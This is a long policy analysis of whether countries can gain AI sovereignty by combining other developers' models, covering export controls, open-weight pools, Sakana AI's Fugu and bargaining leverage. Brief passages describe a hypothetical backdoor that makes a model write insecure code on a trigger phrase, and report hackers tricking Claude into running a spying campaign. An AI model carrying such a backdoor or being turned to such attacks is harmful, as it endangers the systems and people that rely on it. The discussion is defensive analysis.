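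The rule has gaps. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media companies. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, if it became law, would give the government more direct power over remote use.

These restrictions don't currently stop a Japanese or Canadian ministry from renting American chips, but they show that the US government can make cloud companies check who their customers are and refuse some of them. Chatham House recommends going further by controlling what people can run on AI systems, at what scale, and who can reach frontier systems through the cloud.

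Buying chips instead of renting them removes the risk that a provider will cut off the service, but American law still applies to the chips. If the owner of a data centre in Osaka bought Nvidia chips for Japanese customers and later began serving Chinese companies above the threshold, it would need an American licence. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations. Neither the licence rule nor the bill would let the US government switch off a ministry's own machines, so a country that already has its chips is much safer than one that rents them or is still waiting for delivery.

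A country could rent most of its capacity and own enough for essential work. On the assumptions above, the 24 chips that hold a pool of three models could answer 240,000 requests a day with a five-step workflow. That is 2.4% of the national demand in the example, but it might keep hospitals and emergency services running while the government looked for another supplier.

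## Who controls the models that are combined?

A country that owns its chips still needs models to run on them, and those models are usually made by somebody else. Sakana AI argues that no single supplier matters much, because Fugu can switch to other models if any provider withdraws. In September it made the stronger claim that a pool of swappable models "guarantees supply chain resilience by design".

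The table shows estimates of what three kinds of system would lose in four situations. A company owns the Fugu-type service, which mainly calls American proprietary models, as Fugu Ultra did in June. The country runs the other two systems, including the orchestrator, on its own machines.

| Event | Fugu-type service | Self-hosted open-weight pool | Domestic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American developer withdraws | At once: some quality. After a year: little more, if rivals keep improving. | At once: nothing. After a year: any new open models from that developer. | At once: nothing. After a year: nothing, unless it builds on that developer's weights. |
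| The United States restricts all its frontier models | At once: its strongest workers. After a year: a wider gap to the frontier. | At once: nothing. After a year: perhaps new American weights, and some speed of progress elsewhere. | At once: nothing. After a year: the same as the open pool, if it builds on open weights. |
| China or its companies stop publishing strong weights | At once: nothing. After a year: little, if Chinese models stay on sale as services. | At once: nothing. After a year: up to a year of progress by its main suppliers. | At once: nothing. After a year: a current base to build on, unless it trains from scratch. |
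| The orchestrator's operator fails or faces restrictions | At once: the whole service. After a year: whatever the customer could not rebuild. | Nothing, because the country runs the orchestrator. | Nothing, for the same reason. |

### If one American developer withdraws

Sakana AI has a good case that using several suppliers makes a customer less likely to lose service. Suppose each of three suppliers has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year, independently of the others. A customer that can use any of the three has a 0.1% chance of losing them all that year, compared with a 10% chance of losing service for a customer that relies on one.

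If one developer left, quality would fall, but often not by much. The next table shows how far the best available score would drop, based on The Decoder's list of each worker's scores on Sakana AI's eleven June benchmarks.

| Developer that leaves | Benchmarks affected | Average drop over all eleven | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Opus 4.8) | 3 | 1.5 points | 10.6 (SWE-Bench Pro) |
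| OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | 4 | 1.4 points | 6.9 (MRCRv2) |
| Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 3 | 0.4 points | 2.8 (SciCode) |

The calculation assumes a router that always picks the best worker for each benchmark, so Fugu's own losses could be larger or smaller. The average losses are small, but the losses on some benchmarks are large. A help desk might not notice the loss of Claude, but for a team maintaining large software projects, the score on the most relevant test would fall by more than ten points.

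Everyday Fugu could probably adjust quickly, because customers can already exclude providers or models from its pool. The pools of Fugu Ultra and Fugu Max are fixed. Sakana AI says Max's pool is fixed because Max has to weigh both cost and performance when it chooses workers. The company offers enterprise customers custom configurations on request. So Sakana AI can change the pool in any version of Fugu, but most customers can change it only in the everyday one.

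A developer could also stop supplying Sakana AI without leaving the market. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers from using its service to build a competing product, and restrict resale of that service. Sakana AI presumably has permission to use Claude in Fugu. But in June it advertised Fugu Ultra as a match for Anthropic's best models while relying on Anthropic for one of the three named worker models.

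### If the United States restricts all its frontier models

The 0.1% figure assumes that suppliers withdraw independently. Let p be each supplier's own chance of withdrawing in a year, n the number of suppliers, and c the chance that their government restricts them all. Then

probability of losing them all = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

If each American supplier has a 10% chance of cutting off a customer independently of the others, and there is a 2% chance that the US government cuts off all of them at once, a customer with one supplier has an 11.8% chance of losing all access. That chance falls to 2.1% with three suppliers and 2.0% with ten, so adding American suppliers beyond the first few barely reduces the risk. Reducing it further requires adding models that the US government cannot restrict.

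These probabilities are invented, but a joint restriction would take only a few letters like the one that stopped Fable 5. The Decoder objected on launch day that Fugu has fewer options if several top providers restrict access together.

Fugu might keep running today on open-weight models alone, since Fugu Max's pool includes many of them. Its answers would be about as good as those models can produce together. Some ministries would barely notice, but those with large software projects would lose a great deal, because GLM-5.2 trailed furthest on software in CAISI's tests.

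A self-hosted open-weight pool would work just as well after such an order, but its next models might come more slowly. The US government could stop American developers from publishing new weights. It has no control over Chinese weights, but it can slow their developers by limiting their chips. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese developers still train frontier models largely on foreign chips, which they access through partners outside China. The November rule restricts that access.

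### Where do strong open weights come from?

GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, among the strongest open-weight models of 2026, all come from China. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) found that most Chinese developers publish their weights. Alibaba's Qwen was the largest model family on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, with more than 100,000 derivatives. Baidu once kept its models closed but now publishes some of its flagship models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

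Users outside China have come to rely on these models. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). A partner at the American investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that, among companies that pitch to the firm and use open models, about 80% use Chinese ones (Taipei Times, 2026). That is one investor's impression of start-ups, so it is weak evidence of what governments use.

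Some models released under other names in other countries are also built on Chinese weights. The American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi K2.5, and Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. Even if Singapore's model counts as domestic, it depends on a foreign developer for its next base model, as Sakana AI's Namazu does.

American developers are a weaker alternative. OpenAI, Google and NVIDIA all publish some weights, but OpenAI and Google sell their strongest models only as services. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, goes too far in writing that American companies keep even their older models closed.

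### Are China and its companies limiting open releases?

Some Chinese companies already hold back their best models for commercial reasons. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, then published its top model's weights again with Qwen 3.8. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports that Alibaba's engineers wanted to publish everything while its managers cared more about API revenue.

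Smaller companies have more reason to keep their models open. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said the company would not get into the American market without open models, because customers there would not accept its API. A foreign bank that refuses to send its data to a Chinese company can still run that company's open model on its own machines.

During 2026, the Chinese government has moved closer to controlling model releases. In early summer, the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open-weight ones. TNW's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* reported that officials had not decided anything and that any limits might apply only to future models.

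On 16 October two ministries published a draft revision of China's list of technologies subject to export bans or restrictions. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would add 14 technologies to the prohibited section and 26 to the restricted one. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that these include technology for generating malicious code, which the draft would prohibit, and for discovering vulnerabilities, which it would restrict.

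The proposed cyber controls could greatly affect defenders. The best exploit-writing result so far for open-weight models came from a system running GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai had already released when the draft appeared. A later model with stronger hacking skills might need permission to be exported from China, and might not get it.

Releases have not stopped, however. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to publish models openly and license them abroad. Registration is much milder than a ban, but it gives officials a chance to stop a release before anyone can download the model.

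The American order of June stopped remote use, whereas the Chinese draft would affect self-hosted pools. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but excludes access through APIs. A Fugu-type service could therefore keep calling Chinese models over the internet, while a self-hosted pool could lose its supply of new weights.

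This supports part of Sakana AI's argument. A pool with American services, Chinese services and downloaded weights would lose only some of its models under either measure. But the customer would have to send some of its data to China, which many governments would refuse to do.

Webster thinks the Chinese government could stop open releases but has so far judged the risks acceptable. Open models bring Chinese companies customers and prestige, and because China is about six months behind the United States, it can watch for dangers to appear there first. A major incident could change the government's judgement. The lab leaders who met the Asia Society's researchers reported no government pressure to close their models, but the researchers suspect that support for openness is less durable than those leaders believe.

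If Chinese officials intervene, they will probably start with the most capable models. A country trying to match a restricted American model for hacking or defence could then find that China had restricted its own equivalent for the same reason.

The US government might also limit the use of Chinese weights. Cheung and Wang note that by July, discussion in Washington had shifted towards banning open-weight models by country of origin and requiring origin labels. A US ban could stop an American cloud company from hosting the models for a French ministry, though it would not directly bind the ministry if it ran them on its own machines.

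### What happens to weights already downloaded?

Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have been downloaded. The developer does not know where all the copies are, and a copy can run on a disconnected machine without the developer's permission. A government can also keep training the model on its own documents.

The copied model does not get worse at its existing tasks. A version that can process this year's tax forms can process next year's if someone supplies the new rules. But it has no information about developments after its training, including new programming tools and newly discovered types of attack, unless someone adds it.

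A pool that gets no new weights also falls behind newer models, and more attempts soon stop making up the difference. CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 Pro 460 points below GPT-5.5, a gap it put at about eight months. If frontier models keep improving at that rate, the pool will be about 1,150 points behind after a year. On a task that the frontier model solves half the time, the pool needs 11 independent attempts to match it today and would need about 520 a year later, even with a perfect verifier.

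An open-weight model's licence can still limit how people use it. Moonshot and Alibaba ask outside companies that host their newest models for a share of the revenue, according to Webster. A local cloud company that runs Kimi K3 for a ministry might therefore pass this charge on to the ministry. If the company refused to pay, Moonshot could take legal action but could not switch the model off.

American sanctions could complicate such payments. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry objected in October to US sanctions on Chinese AI companies. If sanctions covered a developer that charges hosts, a foreign cloud company might stop offering the model to avoid trouble with its American banks and suppliers.

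### Can a government safely rely on Chinese weights?

Running a model offline removes the most obvious danger, that the developer sees the user's data. The Chinese government values open weights for the same reason. Cheung and Wang explain that holding the weights lets Chinese officials, banks and armed forces use models offline on classified material.

Kimi K3's behaviour is harder to check. American and British government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. The main concern is that attackers could misuse the model. A model that refuses less may even be more useful to a government's own security team, but an agency that offers it to the public would have to add its own safeguards.

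Webster also notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights. A foreign ministry that used one to summarise news about Taiwan could get slanted summaries even if the model ran without any connection to China. The ministry could test for this by comparing them with summaries from other countries' models.

Deliberate sabotage would be much harder to find. A developer could in principle train a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appears, and testers who never used the phrase would see nothing wrong. The Kimi K3 finding is about how readily the model helps attackers, so it isn't evidence for or against this kind of hidden behaviour. Combining models offers some protection, because a model from another developer can review the code. People and ordinary security tools should also check code for important systems, whichever model wrote it.

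### Do open-weight models depend on the restricted ones?

Distillation could make an open-weight pool depend on the models it is supposed to replace. If its developers train partly on answers from Claude or GPT, cutting off access to those models would also slow the pool's progress.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both accused Chinese developers such as DeepSeek of doing this, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic told to cut off non-U.S. access*. Neither company offers its models in China, so the developers would have had to get around existing restrictions. If the accusations are right, Chinese developers find these answers valuable, but another ban might not stop them.

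The effect on a pool depends on s, the share of open-weight progress that would disappear without distillation. If open-weight developers would otherwise keep pace with the frontier, then after t months

lag = present lag + s × t

Epoch AI estimated in May that open models lag the frontier by four months. After a year, the lag grows to 5.2 months if s is 10%, 7 months if s is 25%, and 10 months if s is 50%. In each case the open models keep improving, but more slowly than the frontier.

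There is little agreement about the size of s. American companies have a commercial interest in saying that cheaper rivals copied them, and the rivals have an interest in denying it. Cheung and Wang report that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has 5% of American computing power and is two years behind as a result. The measured lag of open-weight models is much shorter. If Liang is right that the shortage of computing power alone would put China two years behind, something else is closing much of the gap.

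That could be distillation, but it could also be better algorithms or research that American companies have published. Chatham House credits synthetic data for part of DeepSeek's efficiency, but even that data can come from another company's model. Open-weight models lag longer on private benchmarks than on public ones. This could mean that they have copied good answers to familiar questions without gaining the same general ability, but tuning for public tests would produce the same pattern.

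Distillation is also less useful to a domestic developer that follows the rules. Anthropic forbids customers to use its service to train competing models. In its terms of service, Sakana AI (2026) forbids using Fugu or its answers to develop any new machine-learning model, so a Canadian laboratory could not lawfully train a replacement on Fugu's answers. It could distil open-weight models instead, where their licences allow it.

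### If the orchestrator's operator fails or faces restrictions

A Fugu customer has several worker models but only one orchestrator. If Sakana AI closed the service, customers would lose access to all the workers through Fugu, even if the developers were still selling their models.

Sakana AI can end a customer's contract for any reason with 15 days' written notice. It can suspend the service sooner if the law requires it or if it sees an urgent safety or security need. It does not guarantee uptime and accepts no liability for damage caused by government orders or failures of outside providers. Businesses often accept such terms for an online service, but these terms would be a poor basis for running a hospital network.

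Much of Europe cannot buy Fugu because its terms exclude the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. The company may block connections from these places.

American law also applies to Fugu through its customer contract. Customers may not make the service available to countries under US embargoes or to people and companies on US restricted lists. For customers outside Japan, California law governs the agreement, and disputes go to arbitration seated in Los Angeles. An Indonesian ministry that chose a Japanese supplier to depend less on the United States would still be signing a contract governed by California law.

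The standard terms also rule out much of what governments do. Customers may not enter personal information about anyone, which would exclude most of a tax office's work. Sakana AI's *Usage Policy* (2026) requires the company's prior written approval for national security, military and intelligence uses.

Japan is in a stronger position because Sakana AI is a domestic company, and its contracts with users there fall under Japanese law and the Tokyo District Court. But a domestic supplier can also fail or withdraw. According to Cheung and Wang, two Chinese legal scholars argue that a closed domestic model keeps data in the country and allows oversight, but its owner can still cut off the service.

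A customer that lost Fugu could buy the workers directly and fairly quickly build a simpler orchestrator, such as one that follows written instructions, like Meng and Zhang's ODSA. The customer would lose what Sakana AI's orchestrator had learned about which worker suits which task, and might need months of testing to recover it. Since Sakana AI already negotiates custom terms with enterprise customers, a government could ask for a longer notice period and a copy of the orchestrator to run itself if the company failed.

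## Is matching performance enough for sovereignty?

Even if a combined system matched the best restricted model on every task a country cared about, another government might still be able to take it away. How much that matters depends on what the country wants sovereignty for, and the main writers on the subject disagree about that.

### Having several suppliers

Sakana AI equates sovereignty with having options. Its co-founder and chairman, Ren Ito, made this case in *AI sovereignty is about options, not ownership* (2026), an essay published in the Korea Times the day after the company launched Fugu Ultra. Ito argues that AI changes too fast for a national model to pay off. Rivals match a leading model within months, so even a country that spends tens of billions of dollars is unlikely to keep up. He says countries should make sure they can use the best models wherever they appear, much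 as they buy energy from several places.

Ito calls relying on several frontier models "its own form of deterrence", because a foreign state gains little by restricting one model if a government can easily switch to another.

But Ito also says orchestration is not enough. A country must be able to test models for itself, combine them with national data, and interpret the results without depending on outsiders. Sakana AI keeps Fugu's choice of models secret and bars personal information, so a government would have to build these abilities separately.

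The argument also depends on who controls the suppliers. June's pool was all American, so a customer trying to deter the US government effectively had one supplier. Ito partly allows for this by advising America's allies to make preserving their access their first priority, which is a diplomatic task.

### Controlling the data and the machines

A country can instead aim to control where its AI runs and what data it uses, and to be able to leave a supplier. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that few countries could train a frontier model but many could run models at home. It estimates that running open-weight or licensed models for government and essential services would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting a model to a national language would cost a few million more, and staff to test and operate the models would cost tens of millions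 a year.

In *Programmable Sovereignty*, García-Herrero and Dutta (2026) want groups of countries to set rules for AI together and back them with a small shared stock of computing power. They argue that rules alone are weak because whoever owns the underlying system can withdraw it. Countries that could keep critical services running would be able to absorb the loss and negotiate a return, a benefit the two economists describe as reversibility rather than immunity.

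A self-hosted pool of open-weight models suits this aim well. It only has to work well enough that losing access to Fable 5 is not a disaster, even if it doesn't match Fable 5's performance.

The US government promotes its own version of AI sovereignty. In February, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told governments to adopt American infrastructure and models while their own companies developed alternatives (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He called complete self-sufficiency unrealistic for any country. He summed up the US offer as "They build it; it's yours," and promised sovereign infrastructure, data and models within each partner's borders.

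That is a fair description of a data centre or a downloaded model, but not of a hosted frontier model, as Commerce showed four months later when it cut off foreign users of Fable 5. Consensus Drift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty* points out that Kratsios never said what would assure partners of continued access. It calls for the United States to offer such an assurance, but concedes that the assurance could not be absolute, because no American government would promise to keep supplying a country that became an adversary.

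### Bargaining for the best models

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks that controlling a weaker model may not be enough. He expects attackers to get AI nearly as good as the best by stealing models, bypassing their safeguards or downloading open weights. A country with weaker AI than its adversaries therefore accepts "a security deficit it cannot afford". Leicht is writing mainly about middle powers, countries with substantial economies but no frontier developer. He argues that since they can't build frontier AI, they should import it under long-term agreements backed by their governments.

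Leicht separates three risks of importing AI and proposes a remedy for each. A combined system helps most with the mildest of them.

| Risk | Leicht's remedy | What a combined system would add |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier raises prices or offers a weaker product | Software that lets the country change models | A great deal, since an orchestrator is software of this kind |
| The supplier diverts scarce computing power to other customers | Providers in several places, and some domestic chips | Some help, but several calls per task use more of what is scarce |
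| The supplier or its government ends access | Secure data centres for the most sensitive work, and a weaker developer in a friendly country | Protection only if the workers run on machines the country controls |

A country has to offer something in return for guaranteed access. In *Cut Off*, Leicht suggests cheap energy for American companies' data centres. If a company broke its promise, the host country could cut off the energy, leaving the company with an expensive building it could not run. If the US government tried to restrict access, the companies would have a reason to lobby against the restrictions.

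The United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney makes a similar case for Australia, which waited two months for access to Mythos Preview. The centre wants Australia to press for priority access for trusted allies, or for a tiered system that reserves the strongest models for security agencies and vetted organisations. It argues that the United States would benefit too, because allies with good AI can contribute more to collective security.

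The main weakness of such deals is that a company can promise only what its government allows. According to Consensus Drift, the June order reportedly cut off even the UK's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time. Days later, in *The Moonshot* (2026), Leicht wrote that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI" under such a volatile administration. He still considered access deals the best policy for now.

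### Training a frontier model together

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that countries without a frontier model must either depend on American or Chinese systems, and risk exploitation by those states, or hold back and fall behind economically and militarily. The group, which includes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, proposes that middle powers pool their computing power, data and researchers to train a model they jointly own. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

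They reject open-weight models as a lasting substitute. Some licences forbid important uses, as Meta's Llama licence does for most military work. As open models become more dangerous, security agencies will press developers not to release them. By this standard, a country whose combined system matched Fable 5 would still be weak, because it would have no right to the next generation of worker models.

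Joint ownership comes closest to full sovereignty but costs far more than combining models. Abecassis and colleagues project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and the computing cluster for it $20.6 billion. Leicht estimates the whole project would cost about $500 billion over four years. His figure is much higher because it covers about three million advanced chips, years of experiments, and salaries high enough to attract researchers from American companies. It also includes about $80 billion to maintain public support, for example through electricity subsidies.

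The partners would also need American chips, at least at first. Leicht suggests they could threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need, but calls this highly risky. He doubts governments will take on such a project.

Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes a cheaper joint project, an open model one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the market competitive without trying to overtake the leading models. Such a model would be valuable in a pool because neither the American nor the Chinese government could stop the next version simply by giving an order to a domestic company.

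Leicht objects to this kind of compromise. He argues that a model some months behind the frontier will not help a country if frontier AI is decisive and the United States restricts access to it. If the United States doesn't restrict access, the country can import the best models instead. The same objection applies to a combined system that falls short of the frontier.

But the June order, which covered two models and lasted 18 days, fits neither case. A country facing short or partial interruptions can benefit from a weaker substitute, just as a hospital benefits from a backup generator that couldn't power it for a year. Governments also have to decide what to build before they know which kind of restriction they will face. Leicht himself accepts that developers a little behind the frontier reduce American leverage "a bit" and that their models work well where the best model isn't needed.

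### Is self-sufficiency worth wanting?

Some writers think the pursuit of national self-sufficiency does harm. Frazier warned on the website Lawfare in 2025 that governments that treat AI as a strategic asset will concentrate it in approved institutions and favour military uses over health or education. Countries would then see each other's precautions as threats, making the rivalry they feared more likely. Frazier proposed agreements under which countries share AI by default and have to justify withholding it. The Commerce Department did the reverse in June by requiring Anthropic to get permission before sharing.

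Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, objects on economic grounds in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. He argues that forty countries building forty national models would achieve only "synchronized mediocrity", and that a country should invent something new within a coalition of trusted partners and buy the rest. He points out that the United States had no national maker of 5G network equipment, so it bought from allies and put its effort into the software and services that run over the network.

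The duplication Helberg describes would be wasteful, but the 5G comparison is weak. A radio mast keeps working for years after its maker stops selling, while a hosted model stops as soon as its supplier turns it off. Consensus Drift adds that a strategy for protecting profits does not explain why a government builds things, since it may want a fallback or bargaining power even if it never makes a profit.

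Economic research supports selective diversification over either national self-sufficiency or full reliance on partners. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, finds that trade and finance fragment inefficiently when many countries separately reduce their dependence on a dominant power. It estimates that countries could get much of the security with little fragmentation by diversifying only the key inputs that a dominant power controls. Combining existing models fits that advice better than training forty new ones, but it requires someone to keep publishing good models. Frazier expects open projects to suffer if governments move AI research into secure national laboratories.

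### How far behind can a country afford to be?

Much of the disagreement is about whether a country can tolerate AI that is some months old. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian research institute oiip, says that countries outside the contest for global dominance can get "strategically sufficient" AI without building a frontier model, at least for now. ORF Middle East considers Chinese open-weight models good enough for most business work. Leicht replies that AI will make competition so close that small differences decide who wins, as they already do in high-speed financial trading.

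Both can be right, because some tasks have a fixed standard and others are contests. A model that translates a hospital leaflet accurately is good enough even if a better one exists, but a trading firm's model has to beat the competition. Fixed standards become easier to meet over time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. These improvements don't help in a contest, because rivals improve too.

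A task with a fixed standard can also become a contest. For example, once accountants start using frontier models to find loopholes, a tax office reading returns has to compete with them. Leicht expects this to happen widely, with AI-written legal challenges and regulatory filings overwhelming governments that lack comparable systems.

Security is the clearest example of a contest, and a lag of a few months can matter a great deal there. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about a simulated attack. The best public models could complete more than half of it, whereas those available eighteen months earlier had barely got started. Each attempt cost about £65. A defender whose model was eighteen months old would have had little idea what an attacker could do with a new one.

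Even so, the size of the security deficit depends on the attacker. A criminal gang limited to open-weight models has no better AI than a ministry with the same models. But a state with its own frontier model has better AI than the ministry, and so does a group that can misuse a commercial one. In 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers tricked Claude into doing most of the work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations.

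Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run attack campaigns seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Sorting security alerts, prioritizing repairs and reviewing code do not need the best model either. Woodward and Rogoyski call a capability that trails the frontier "a floor, not parity", which fits the test results for open-weight models.

### Would suppliers restrict access together?

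Ito's argument works best if restrictions fall on one supplier at a time. Competition gives some reason to expect this, since a company that keeps access open can win customers from one that cuts it off, as OpenAI and Google could in June.

However, suppliers can restrict access together even without a government order. In *Cut Off*, written in May, Leicht observed that OpenAI had followed Anthropic in limiting the release of its strongest cybersecurity model. Both companies did so because criminals might misuse the models. Both also want to stop competitors from copying their models, and both have a limited supply of chips. If demand outgrows supply, each may serve its most valuable customers first.

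Joint restrictions are therefore most likely for the most dangerous skills, which a country would also most want for defence. A pool of proprietary models might lose its ability to find flaws in software while still drafting letters well.

Restrictions could also be hard to notice. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) suggests that different countries could receive different versions of the same American systems. An orchestrator would keep calling the weaker versions, and its users might notice only slightly worse answers. This makes Ito's point about independent testing more important, because a country that regularly measured its models would be more likely to notice the change.

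The next table combines the two questions, on the assumption that the combined systems perform as well as their supporters hope and that the open-weight pool is some months behind the frontier.

| | Suppliers restrict access one at a time | Suppliers restrict access together |
|---|---|---|
| A lag of some months is tolerable | Either kind of pool works. Proprietary models save the country from buying chips. | A self-hosted open-weight pool is enough. A proprietary pool fails. |
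| A lag of some months is not tolerable | A proprietary pool works, if it really matches the model the country lost. | Neither pool is enough. The country needs guaranteed access or a frontier model of its own. |

One country can be in all four positions at once. Its benefits office may tolerate a lag that its intelligence service cannot, and suppliers may agree about restricting hacking skills but disagree about restricting translation. A government would do better to ask these questions about each important use than to choose one kind of sovereignty for everything.

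### Does a fallback help if nobody uses it?

A fallback can be valuable in negotiations even if the country never switches to it. Suppose a foreign government threatens to cut off a frontier model unless the country makes a concession. Let A be the value of using that model for a year, B the value of the best alternative, and S the cost of switching. Refusing then costs the country

A − B + S

and it should give in only if the concession costs less than that. With invented numbers, suppose A is 100. If the best alternative is worth 30 and switching costs 10, the foreign government can extract a concession worth up to 80. A combined system worth 85, with a switching cost of 5, reduces that to 20. The country gains from having built the system even though it never stops using the frontier model.

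The alternative can be small. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), by the same three economists, argues that a dominant power's leverage falls quickly once it loses near-total control. A country has almost no alternatives when one supplier holds 95% of a market, but it has real options when that share is 85%. After 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones, which the economists think helps explain why Western financial sanctions had a muted effect after 2022. Most of their evidence comes from finance, though. Unlike a payment system, which can stay useful for years without matching its rivals, a pool of AI models falls behind whenever a better model appears.

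The alternative must also be outside the threatening government's reach. If the United States could withdraw the workers too, B would return to 30 and S to 10, and the country would again face a demand of up to 80. A pool of American models helps in bargaining with Anthropic over prices but hardly at all with the US government. Open weights on the country's own machines help with both. A Chinese service would help against the United States but would give China some leverage.

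Governments can also threaten to withhold several things at once. If the United States also threatened to withhold chips or shared intelligence worth another 50, the country would face demands of up to 70 with its combined system and 130 without it. The system would still be worth having, but the country could no longer refuse most demands.

Bargaining power doesn't help against a restriction that isn't meant as a threat. Leicht argues that the June order was about domestic cybersecurity and that allies lost access as a side effect, without anyone seriously considering them. Japan's alternatives would not have deterred officials who weren't thinking about Japan, so in such a case a fallback helps only when people use it.

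*How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposes that European countries maintain, as a fallback, the people, data, computing power and open-weight models needed to produce a "good enough" replacement in a crisis. In normal times, the same engineers would adapt models for ordinary work. The paper compares this fallback to Japan's nuclear industry, which could support a weapons programme fairly quickly even though Japan has no nuclear weapons.

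An orchestrator could make that replacement easier, but governments would still have to practise it. Ward-Jackson and McBride want public services to change model providers routinely, so that staff know how to do it in an emergency. They also want governments to agree in advance what counts as a crisis, as NATO members have for an armed attack. Without that agreement, a coalition could easily have spent the whole June restriction deciding whether to respond.

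## What have companies and governments outside the United States chosen to build?

Chips and engineers are expensive, so what companies and governments have paid for since June 2026 gives some idea of whether they think combining other people's models is enough. This evidence is imperfect because national models bring prestige, and governments often fund them partly to support local industry. A company that trains on subsidised chips also doesn't bear the full cost if its model is a poor investment, and many of the projects began before the June order.

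Budgets also understate interest in orchestration. Orchestrators cost far less than large models, so a ministry could rely heavily on an orchestrator that never appeared in a national plan.

Sakana AI's choices are the most informative, because the company proposed orchestration as a blueprint for sovereignty and has since decided to train its own model.

### Sakana AI's three pillars

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, which takes most of the computing power, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and behave as its users need. A company that starts from someone else's open weights can skip most or all of the pre-training.

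When Ha set out his three pillars of Japanese AI sovereignty on 26 October 2026, Sakana AI had a product or a plan for each. Fugu provides orchestration, Namazu was made by post-training, and Sawara will be the first language model series that the company pre-trains itself.

Fugu and Namazu rely on other developers' models. Sawara would not, but Sakana AI would have to find the data, chips and staff to pre-train it.

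### What further training added to Namazu

Sakana AI's *Sakana Namazu Small* (2026), published on 25 November, introduced a 30-billion-parameter model. The company took the pre-trained base of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, pre-trained it further and did all the post-training itself. The work drew on research supported by GENIAC, a programme that Japan's economy ministry and the public funding agency NEDO run to strengthen Japanese AI development.

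At one byte per parameter, the model's weights would take up 30 GB, about a tenth of the memory of one B300 chip. Sakana AI plans to offer the model to customers who want to run it on their own machines.

The company compared Namazu Small with NVIDIA's finished version of Nemotron 3 Nano, which is the same size, and with Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters. The table shows averages of the scores the company published.

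| Type of task | Benchmarks | Nemotron 3 Nano | Nemotron 3 Super | Namazu Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 9 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 59.9 |
| Using documents and following instructions | 8 | 53.9 | 56.4 | 67.1 |
| Knowledge | 8 | 47.6 | 57.8 | 53.2 |
| All | 25 | 50.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

Namazu Small had a higher average score than a model four times its size, but it beat that model on only 13 of the 25 benchmarks. Its lead would shrink from 3.8 points to 2.4 without BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, on which it scored 73.5 and the larger model scored 36.1.

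The model is poor at recalling facts. On Japanese SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it scored 8.0, compared with 9.2 for Nano and 24.9 for Super. It also trailed Super by 11.5 points on a test of Japanese law. Sakana AI's training made the model much better at finding and using information, but no better at answering short factual questions in Japanese from memory.

At an agency that keeps its computers off the internet, Namazu Small could not search the web, so it would depend on the documents the agency gave it. The scores suggest that it would use those documents well.

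Sakana AI chose the benchmarks, many of which match the uses it had trained Namazu Small for, and compared the model only with NVIDIA's. But Namazu Small and NVIDIA's Nano share a base model, so the ten-point difference between their averages is still good evidence that a local company can adapt an open-weight model for particular uses.

### Why is Sakana AI training its own model?

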